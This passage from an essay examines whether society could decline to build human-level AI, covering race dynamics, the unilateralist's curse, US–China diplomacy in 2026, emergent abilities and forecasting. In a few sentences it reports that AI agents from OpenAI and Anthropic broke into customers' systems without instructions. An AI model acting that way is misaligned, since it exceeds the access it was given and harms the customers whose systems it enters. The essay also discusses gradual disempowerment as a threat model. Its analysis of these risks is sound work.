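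But people who have seen the same evidence often still disagree, and sometimes the evidence is too dangerous to share. Bostrom and colleagues propose that groups defer in how they act, even if they keep their own opinions. If all ten accepted a majority vote, at least six would have to make the same mistake, which happens about 0.6% of the time. Even letting the tallest person decide would cut the chance of a mistake from 89% to 20%, though they doubt such a rule would be adopted. Groups that cannot communicate can demand stronger evidence before acting, and should demand more as the number of groups grows. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also objects to the idea that the curse affects every kind of agent.

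Deferring is harder to arrange for AI than for rabbits. Bostrom and colleagues note that if everyone obeys national law, the same problem reappears between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to permit it. For a vote, someone must also decide who can take part. If only those able to build the AI can vote, the vote excludes everyone who could have acquired the ability but didn't because they thought the project was a bad idea. A vote among today's AI companies would have that bias, since many of the people most opposed to building AGI have not founded AI companies. Bostrom and colleagues consider including everyone affected, which would bring the vote closer to a decision by society, but they leave open who should vote.

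The same arithmetic can also make restraint harder. If a treaty needs all ten governments to ratify it, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty fails 89% of the time. Agreements that take effect once most of the important countries have joined avoid this problem, but they leave some builders outside, and one willing builder is enough to produce a dangerous AI.

Bostrom and colleagues raise the objection to their own advice that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The essay *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends unilateral action in general. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that successes may be easier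 to remember, and that unilateral action may have done good in the past because institutions were too hostile to new ideas. Neither answer settles how often dissidents are right. But Ellsberg's leak could not have killed everyone, and good average results from dissent offer little reassurance about an action that could.

The formula also describes the present AI industry poorly in at least two ways. AI companies read the same research and hire from each other, so their judgements are far from independent, which lowers the chance that one of them goes ahead when the others hold back. They also stand to make a great deal of money, which raises that chance. The 89% figure illustrates how quickly small individual chances add up, and is not an estimate of the chance that someone builds human-level AI.

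### When the prize destroys the winner

People who say that competition leaves no choice often have in mind the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building, whatever the other side does, yet both end up worse off if both build than if neither does. Grace argues that AI may not be like this if it could kill the people who build it. She compares three two-player games. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, worth 10. In what she calls a suicide race, everyone loses their 10 if anybody builds. In the third game, if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses everything and a 50% chance that the ordinary arms race follows.

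| | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only one builds | Builder 9, other −10 | Builder −11, other −10 | Builder −1, other −10 |
| Both build | −1 each | −11 each | −6 each |

In the arms race, a player should build even if the other holds back, because building yields 9 and holding back yields 0. In the suicide race, no player should ever build. In the mixed game, the best move depends on what the other player does. Holding back is better if the other holds back, since it yields 0 rather than −1, but building is better if the other builds, since it yields −6 rather than −10. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, and a player abandons it only by mistake or out of fear of what the other will do.

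The conclusion depends heavily on the chance of ruin. With Grace's other numbers unchanged, the game is an ordinary arms race if that chance is below 45% and a suicide race if it is above 90%. Players should copy each other only if the chance is between those figures. Someone who accepted these payoffs and the surveyed researchers' median estimate of a 5–10% chance of ruin would build human-level AI.

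Grace says that her payoffs are made up. The most doubtful is the payoff for extinction, which she treats as equal to losing everything to a rival. If extinction were ten times as bad, a loss of 100 instead of 10, building alone would stop being worthwhile once the chance of extinction exceeded about 8%, which is within the range the researchers gave. On that assumption, an American or Chinese government that expected the other to hold back would have a selfish reason to hold back too.

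Treating extinction as worse does not, however, change the best choice for a government that expects its rival to build. In Grace's game, the chance of ruin is the same whether one player builds or both do, so a player who holds back alone faces the same danger and may also lose everything to the rival. That player should build unless the chance of ruin is above 90%, however bad extinction would be. Fear of extinction can therefore support an agreement between rivals without giving either a reason to stop alone.

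Grace also built a model in which each side divides its effort between safety and capability, and a side can sometimes do better by holding back even if its opponent does not. In one of her examples, unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the opponent puts all its effort into capability, and a side that puts all its effort into safety has no chance of finishing first. Safety is still the better choice, because half of its benefit carries over to the opponent, who would otherwise win with no safety at all. The result depends on the assumptions, and Grace does not consider the model very realistic. She claims that racing is not obviously right even where it sounds right.

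The payoff argument cannot by itself show that anyone will stop, because players have to know which game they are in. Two governments with the same payoffs can behave differently if one puts the risk at 2% and the other at 20%. An optimistic government sees an arms race and builds, which gives even a worried rival a reason to build. Grace thinks communication could help. She wrote in 2022 that if the United States would regulate AI were it not for its fear of China, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

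### The United States and China in 2026

The United States and China did talk about AI in the autumn of 2026. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that their governments had just held a dialogue on it. The Chinese president, Xi Jinping, made a state visit to Washington in late September. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), at the White House Xi urged safeguards that would keep AI "under human control", while President Donald Trump resisted curbs.

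CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the US and Chinese governments agreed at a three-day summit to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which blurs the difference between existing systems and ones a society might still refuse to build.

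An incident hotline can make a race less dangerous, but it does not commit either country to build less or more slowly. If an AI system attacked a Chinese network, for example, American officials could explain that nobody had ordered the attack. Such contacts might slightly lower what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity.

Trump ruled out anything more ambitious on the day the governments announced the channel. The United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", he told reporters (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He compared fears about AI to other things he calls hoaxes and said of cooperating with China, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Three days later he said that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones (*Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*,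 Reuters, via KSL). Pressure for regulation had been growing because the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into customers' systems without instructions. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, rejected a moratorium the same week, saying "we'll lose the race to China".

The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in October that Trump had announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies. But he still opposed international rules when he met Xi again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned that regulation could hamper innovation. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi asked the two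 countries to address AI's security risks together and repeated that the technology should remain under human control.

These events support part of the competition view. Trump and Johnson both gave staying ahead of China as their reason for refusing limits, and that reason prevailed even though a rival was publicly asking for cooperation. But it is odd to say there was no choice when a president with considerable power over the industry heard the case for slowing down and rejected it. He also doubted the danger, so his refusal does not show what a government would do if it feared both AI and China.

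His reason for refusing is open to question too. If the United States has a large lead, it can be more careful with less risk of being overtaken. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a known and large enough lead takes full precautions and still wins. But their race has only one round, whereas a country that slows down may lose its lead over time. That would justify limiting how long it slows down, depending on the size of its lead.

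China's position is harder to judge. Xi's repeated appeals are some evidence that Beijing would accept shared rules, and they resemble the opening move Grace described. But a country that is behind has an interest in rules that restrain the one ahead, and a government can call for human control while its companies build as fast as they can. Roytburg describes Beijing as trying to win over the rest of the world with open-source AI, which people elsewhere can download and adapt. More groups can then build on advanced models, and by the logic of the unilateralist's curse, this makes a later halt harder to maintain. The United States has not offered to slow down on the condition that China does too, so nobody knows whether China would.

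Some people who want AI development to slow down also think that rivalry rules out stopping it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He still wants governments to slow frontier AI development through legislation. He also wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

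Only Amodei's point about authoritarian states concerns competition. His other reasons for not wanting a pause, the benefits of AI and the prospect of building it safely, would apply even to a company with no rivals. He thinks competition can improve safety as well as erode it. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in it. He admits a tension in this strategy, because it works best for the leading company, and leading also speeds up the other companies.

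Amodei profits from continuing, which is a reason to be cautious about his judgement that a pause is infeasible. But he also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not make this conditional on other companies stopping, so he implies that a company can still choose to stop on its own, at least if the danger is great enough.

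## The view that a group could reach general capability by surprise

A company can refuse to build something dangerous only if it knows what it is about to build, and some people doubt that AI developers know this. They think a group with a modest aim, such as a better coding assistant, could train a larger model and find that it had built a generally capable system. Human-level AI would then exist before anyone had decided whether to build it.

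The argument depends on the fact that developers can estimate how well a language model will predict text before they train it, but cannot work out from that estimate which tasks the model will be able to do. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous quantity of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss falls very regularly as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), which lets them estimate it in advance. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) notes that this trend holds over more than seven orders of magnitude.

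"Surprise" can mean at least three things here. A model may have an ability that nobody trained it for, which could make general capability an accident. It may have an ability that testing missed, in which case the time for a decision has passed without anyone noticing. Or it may gain an expected ability earlier than people predicted, in which case the builders know what they are doing while everyone else is preparing for a later date.

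### GPT-3 and learning from examples

People who expect general capability to arrive by accident often cite GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020. Earlier models usually needed extra training on thousands of examples to do a new task. GPT-3 could often do one after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports that GPT-3 got 80.2% of three-digit addition problems right when tested this way, while a version with 13 billion parameters instead of 175 billion got less than 10%. Memorization explains little of this, because a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems.

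GPT-3 had abilities that nobody had set out to train, such as addition, but its builders found them while looking for general ability. OpenAI built GPT-3 to test whether larger models would be better at learning from examples in the prompt. An earlier model had done this weakly, scoring 4% on a set of factual questions, and Brown and colleagues reasoned that the ability might improve with size, as loss did. They found fairly smooth improvement on most tasks. Arithmetic was an exception, which they discovered because they had written ten arithmetic tests.

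### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Two years later, Wei and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computing power, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

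Their most telling case is a test called Word in Context, where a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on one version of it, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google then trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model without the main design changes they had suggested, and it beat chance, so some of the best-informed people in the field had misjudged what a larger model could do.

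Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model passes a ten-step task only if it gets every step right. If it gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it passes with probability p^10. The table shows how the pass rate changes as p rises by about ten percentage points from one model to the next.

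| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

The middle column rises steadily, but anyone who looked only at the last column would see three models that fail almost completely, then three whose scores climb quickly. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because the model that gets 60% of steps right has a 55% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

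Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real models. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the scores improved steadily instead of jumping. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but used many more questions, even the small models beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed jumps came from two scoring rules that give either full marks or none.

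Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six tasks, they had found that loss improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. They doubted that scoring fully explained the jumps, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, where a model doesn't have to get every step of a long answer right. But multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, because a model gets no credit for growing confidence in the right option until that option overtakes the others. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the probabilities LaMDA gave to the options, on tasks where its performance had seemed to jump, the jump disappeared.

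The jumps still matter. A machine that gets nine steps of an operation right and then cuts an artery can't do a surgeon's job, so useful or dangerous abilities can still arrive abruptly even if the skills behind them grow smoothly. But the finding suggests that someone could have predicted the jumps. Someone who had measured 70% and then 80% accuracy per step could have guessed that the next model would complete about a third of the tasks. They would have needed to think of the task, break it into steps and test the earlier models on those steps, so no choice of metric would help predict an ability that nobody thought to measure.

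### What later research found

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how suddenly these abilities appear. Some of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that researchers use the word both for abilities that appeared in a jump and for abilities that nobody trained the model to have. An ability can fit either description without fitting the other.

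Some jumps remain even with better scoring. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists several tasks, including French-to-English translation, on which models improved sharply even when they could earn partial credit. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Du and colleagues found some abilities that appear only once a model's loss falls below a threshold, whatever the metric. Developers can forecast loss, so they could forecast such an ability if they knew its threshold, but they may learn the threshold only when a model passes it.

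Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On some of the other 28, larger models did worse, and on others the results were too noisy to show a trend, so a task without smooth improvement isn't necessarily one where models made a sudden leap. Small changes in the experiment could also alter the trend. For example, a test of common sense produced a clean trend in one study and an erratic one in another. Lourie and colleagues think better methods may eventually make prediction reliable, though *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes prediction as a challenge.

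A model's average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than its performance on any one of them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites researchers who predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power the model needed. If different abilities jump at different model sizes, the average improves fairly smoothly. Human-level AI requires many abilities, so progress toward it should be smoother and easier to predict than progress on any single task.

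However, averages are not fully reliable guides. Wei and colleagues report that on a test covering 57 subjects, from law to mathematics, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better on average than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better. The test is multiple-choice, so part of that improvement may come from how it is scored.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models that predict text equally well tend to have the same capabilities, even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance. A small group whose model predicts text as well as an existing one should therefore get roughly the abilities that others have already seen. The group most likely to be surprised is the one whose model predicts text better than any before it.

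### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced such a leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. It was so good at hacking that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, to use in securing important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability into one index. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

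Mythos Preview's gain over earlier models was clearest in exploiting flaws that someone had already identified. The evidence that it was much better at finding flaws is weaker. Twenty-one organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so part of the rise could come from greater spending on the search. In curl, a program that people had already checked very thoroughly, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

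It is uncertain whether Anthropic trained the model to hack. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* calls it a general-purpose language model, which is consistent with its hacking ability being a by-product of better programming and reasoning, but a company can also train a general-purpose model on security problems. Either way, people were watching for the ability. The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes sophisticated abilities throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

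The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview did not break the trend, after accounting for its larger size and the time since earlier models. But he thinks developers' renewed ability to increase model size was itself effectively a break in the trend. A forecaster who expected hacking ability to improve with size could still have been wrong about when a larger model would arrive.

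Testing also understated the model's ability for a while. Epoch AI gives two reasons why some people concluded that it was no better than GPT-5.5. Some tests used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and on others both models already scored close to the maximum. A near-maximum score can establish a minimum level of ability, but it gives little information about how far above that level the model is. Newer, harder tests revealed the gap between the two models. So evaluators knew that the model could hack but at first underestimated how well, which is a mild case of testing missing an ability.

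### Forecasts that expected too little

The hacking results are one example of a wider pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

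Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. On a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier. The largest error was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and in November AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

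He gives two main reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he often assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. On the ten-step task, for example, scores of 0.6% and 2.8% both look like failures, although the second model is much closer to success.

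Most forecasters expected little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. Some people expected faster AI progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the early predictions of AI 2027, a scenario they co-wrote in which AI companies reach superintelligence in 2027. They first estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%.

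These results are some evidence against the idea that developers might build AGI by accident. If developers were regularly stumbling on abilities they had not foreseen, the heads of AI companies should have been among those who underestimated progress. Instead, they slightly overestimated it, although their public statements may overstate what they privately expected, since they had a commercial reason to make bold predictions. The people most surprised were those who would have to take part in any decision by society.

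### The fire alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early alignment researcher, thought those people would not react even if they saw the signs. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley put students in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time.

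In his explanation, each person tries to look calm while checking whether anybody else is worried. A fire alarm solves this problem, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky predicted that there would be plenty of signs of AGI but no alarm, because people would always be able to dispute what a sign meant. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people mostly learned that chess required less general intelligence than they had thought.

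Yudkowsky did not expect experts to settle disputes about how far away AGI is, since they tend to judge the distance by how hard their own work feels, and work at the edge of a field always feels hard. Even inventors can misjudge their own progress. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

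His central prediction has held up well. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and heads of state have called for control of the most capable models, but Trump compares fears about AI to hoaxes. Some people say AGI arrived years ago, others say it is still far off, and no single event has made them agree.

The rest of his account fits events less well. He gave a significant probability to a secret project with few outward signs, like the one that built the atomic bomb, but companies publish test results with their new models. The rush of AI proofs in late 2026 looks more like another of his scenarios, a flood of scientific papers, which he had called implausibly specific. Fear of embarrassment also explains less than it did in 2017. Presidents and chief executives now discuss superintelligence in public, and those who reject limits usually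 say that they doubt the danger or want to stay ahead of China. An undisputed alarm would answer doubts about the danger, but it might only intensify the race with China.

A reader who replied to the essay questioned the comparison. People leave a building when the fire alarm sounds partly because they have practised since childhood, so a society might also train itself to react to a chosen advance in AI. That advance would not have to be proof that AGI was near if people had agreed beforehand how to respond. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore stronger against waiting for a sign that convinces everyone than against choosing a sign in advance.

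### The case for gradual progress

If AI progress is gradual, people may have time to react even without an alarm. AI Impacts, a research group, measures a jump in a technology by how many years of earlier progress it equals. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports that jumps of more than about ten years are rare. The group had verified around five and knew of several other likely ones, but it had not finished searching. Computer chess jumped a little over five years in 2007.

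AI Impacts also examined reasons why AGI might be an exception. One is that developers could copy the first AGI cheaply and soon run huge numbers of copies. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse, and AGI would likewise replace systems that were nearly as good. Another reason is that intelligence might depend on a single simple idea that somebody could find all at once. But people have discovered many simple ideas, and large jumps have still been rare.

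AI Impacts' answer about self-improving AI is less secure. The group says that feedback loops are common and rarely become fast enough to dominate events, so anyone who expects this one to do so needs a special reason, though it admits that a good quantitative model could supply one. The historical comparison also becomes less useful as AI systems do more AI research, because no earlier technology contributed to its own development in that way. AI Impacts treats the whole matter as an open question.

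By its measure, Mythos Preview's seven-month gain was tiny. But the measure compares a gain with the speed of earlier progress, and AI progress is fast. FrontierMath scores, for example, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026. At that speed, seven months of progress can matter more to a society than ten years of progress in a technology that barely changes.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng makes a similar case for calm in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* (2024). He compares all-or-nothing tests to a combination lock that opens only when all ten digits are right. GPT-3 followed a series of steadily improving models, and AlphaGo, which astonished the public by winning at the board game Go in 2016, followed years of smaller gains. Ng concludes that if people keep testing AI systems, they will have plenty of time to notice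 problems.

Ng argues persuasively that abilities grow gradually, but his conclusion about time does not follow. Gradual progress can still be too fast for a legislature that takes two years to pass a law. His condition is also harder to meet than it sounds, because testers have to keep writing harder tests as models reach top scores on the old ones.

Training the most capable models requires data centres that cost billions of dollars, which is a separate reason to doubt that anyone will reach AGI by accident. The companies that pay for them include OpenAI, whose charter names AGI as its aim, and Google DeepMind, which has published its approach to making AGI safe. GPT-3 was already a deliberate bet, with ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its kind. Such a company may be surprised by how capable a new model is, but it was trying to make the model more capable.

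Smaller groups may later reach the same abilities with less money. Wei and colleagues point out that better training data can lower the model size at which an ability appears. But by then, larger companies will usually have shown that the ability exists. The exception would be a cheap new method that let a smaller group overtake them all, which nobody can rule out.

### The surprise that remains

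The most dramatic surprise, in which a group trying to build something modest finds it has built human-level AI, is therefore the least likely. AI systems will probably keep developing single abilities that nobody trained for, and one of these could be dangerous by itself. But general capability consists of many abilities, and the companies closest to it are looking for it.

A more realistic danger is that testers miss an ability. Evaluators underestimated Mythos Preview's hacking ability for a time, even though they were specifically testing for it. General capability would be harder to overlook in a model that the public could use, but a company may keep a stronger model to itself, and then only its staff and chosen testers can discover what the model can do.

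The kind of surprise with the most evidence is that something people expected arrives early. The builders can still stop, since they know roughly what they are trying to make, but everyone else has less time. A parliament that trusted the median researcher's forecast in December 2024 would have planned for AI to solve a famous mathematical problem in about 2054, which was 28 years too late.

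## The view that there is no threshold to decide about

Unlike the proof of a famous theorem, human-level AI may not arrive on a particular date. AI could become more capable through many small, useful improvements, none of which stands out as the one to refuse. People might one day agree that they live with human-level AI but be unable to say when it began. Nobody would have decided whether to build it, because the only choice anyone faced was whether to build a slightly better version of what already existed.

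### The heap of sand

This argument has the same structure as an ancient Greek puzzle about a heap of sand. One grain is not a heap, and adding one grain to something that is not a heap never seems to make it one. It appears to follow that no quantity of sand is a heap. The argument about AI runs as follows:

1. A pocket calculator is not human-level AI.
2. If one system is not human-level AI, then a system that is only slightly better is not human-level AI either.
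3. So no series of slight improvements ever produces human-level AI.

The conclusion is absurd, and philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the second premise. Some think one particular grain turns the sand into a heap, although nobody can know which. Others think being a heap is a matter of degree, and that each grain makes the description a little truer. On both accounts heaps exist, so the lack of a recognisable first moment does not show that human-level AI will never arrive.

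The argument is harder to dismiss when it is applied to choices. If it was reasonable to build the last model, and the next one is more useful and barely more dangerous, it seems reasonable to build the next one too. In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) examined this kind of reasoning by imagining a man who wears a device that causes pain, with a dial of a thousand settings. Each week the man may turn the dial up by one for $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each turn seems worth taking. Yet at the highest settings he is in so much pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to zero.

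The man goes wrong by comparing each setting of the dial only with the one before it, though no single turn is obviously the mistake. He would do better to choose a stopping point in advance, by comparing it with zero, and then keep to it even though one more turn would hardly hurt. A society can do this too. Laws set an age of majority, for example, and limit the alcohol in a driver's blood. Police can measure blood alcohol, and the danger rises with it.

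The heap argument explains why a society that has set no line beforehand is unlikely to stop anywhere, but it does not prove that a society cannot choose. Microsoft and OpenAI recently faced the same lack of a clear line in a contract. According to the newsletter writer natlikethat in *Why there is no AGI*, their 2019 agreement let OpenAI's board declare that it had achieved AGI, which would have ended Microsoft's rights to the technology. In April 2026 the companies replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032. The date does not depend on what AI can do by then, but nobody will be able to dispute whether it has arrived.

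### AI as normal technology

In a 2025 essay for their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone or threshold, and they find this reassuring. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Its builders could be certain that it had worked, and it changed world politics almost at once. They think businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans if a company announced that it had built AGI.

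They find fault with each usual way of defining AGI. They think OpenAI's definition, which requires AI to outperform people at most valuable work, describes the state of the world rather than a machine. However capable an AI system was, it could not outperform a medical researcher unless people let it run large experiments on patients. Other definitions refer to a system's inner workings, such as whether it really understands causes, which are very hard to test. Most definitions therefore rely on test scores, which encourage companies to build systems that do well on tests without necessarily being useful.

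Narayanan and Kapoor call their wider position "AI as normal technology". They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity and computers did, because companies have to design products, train workers and reorganise before they benefit from an invention. They also distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is how much its surroundings let it do. People decide how much power to give a system, however capable it is. A society that never chose whether to build human-level AI would have lost little, because it could still choose where to use the technology and how closely to supervise it. The race between the United States and China would matter less too, since a lead of a few months in building models gives little advantage if adoption takes decades.

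Events since 2025 support part of this view. Todd reviewed forecasts and found that AI's abilities had grown faster than almost everyone expected, while its effects on employment and output had stayed as small as most people predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this gap between what AI can do and what it has changed, but two years of slow change cannot show that change will stay slow.

The distinction between capability and power is weaker for some abilities than for others. A system that is good at hacking can gain access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did when they broke into customers' systems. A society that refuses to use a technology also has to stop the people who want to use it. Once anyone can download a capable model, a legislature that wants AI to remain a supervised tool has to control every user. A decision not to build the model would have involved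 a handful of companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also allows for an exception, recursive self-improvement. They doubt that AI research can speed itself up without limit, because collecting data takes time, computing power is expensive and researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. But they say they could be wrong, and they recommend early warning systems. They add that definitions of AGI would not provide this warning, since a system could count as AGI while being far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without counting as AGI.

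### Influence that drains away

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also anticipates no single critical moment, but argues that the danger comes from adopting AI at all. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because people vote and spend money, and partly because these institutions could not run without human work. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has a reason to keep many of its people healthy, educated and fairly content. If machines could do this work, leaders might still feel goodwill towards their people, but the government would have less reason to look after them.

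The process they fear could begin with ordinary business decisions and continue without anyone planning it or any AI system disobeying people. A company replaces its accountants with AI because its competitors have done so and charge less. As other companies follow, wages make up less of the national income, and the state comes to rely on taxes from the owners of AI systems. Officials then listen more to those owners, who can spend some of their profits on opposing limits to automation. People who get their news and advice from AI may also hear less about why such limits would help them.

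Lazar and Pascal describe a similar process, an absent-minded walk in which people hand authority to machines a little at a time. Kulveit and colleagues give more weight to competition, which puts anyone who refuses the next step at a disadvantage. They also disagree sharply with Narayanan and Kapoor, who think slow adoption gives people decades to correct their mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose the means to correct anything during those decades. A body with the authority to refuse might then become too weak to do so while it waited for a clear reason.

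Retired people are a counterexample. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote, so votes may be enough to protect everyone else too. But pensioners live in states that still depend on workers, and where soldiers and officials could refuse to carry out an order to cancel an election. Countries that depend on oil revenue may be a closer comparison. Governments that need little tax from their citizens have often been less accountable to them, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If AI resembles oil in this respect, the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a great deal.

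These comparisons make gradual disempowerment plausible but do not show how likely it is. Large effects on employment, which would be an early stage of the process, have not appeared yet. Even so, the possibility is a problem for any plan to wait and see, because the harm would grow slowly and become harder to reverse as it grew.

### The argument that AGI is already here

If AGI has no clear starting point, it might already exist. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a commentary in *Nature* in early 2026 that it does. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, published on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, sets out their reasoning. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but point out that people can recognise clear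 cases without one, for example that a human has general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not.

This is a sensible way to deal with the heap, since a person can recognize a sand dune without knowing which grain made it one. Chen and colleagues then argue that people should judge machines' intelligence the way they judge each other's, from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. Part of their evidence is a Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations and guess which partner is human. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual people. Language models had also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Chen and colleagues think people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than this.

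Several philosophers objected in the comments on Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin argued that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. In principle, a gigantic table listing a good reply to every possible conversation would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He therefore thinks it is reasonable, and not a bias, to consider how a machine produces its answers. Daniel Story pointed out that the definition appeals to what humans can do, yet Chen and colleagues dismiss the demand that a machine control a body as human-centred, even though humans can do that too.

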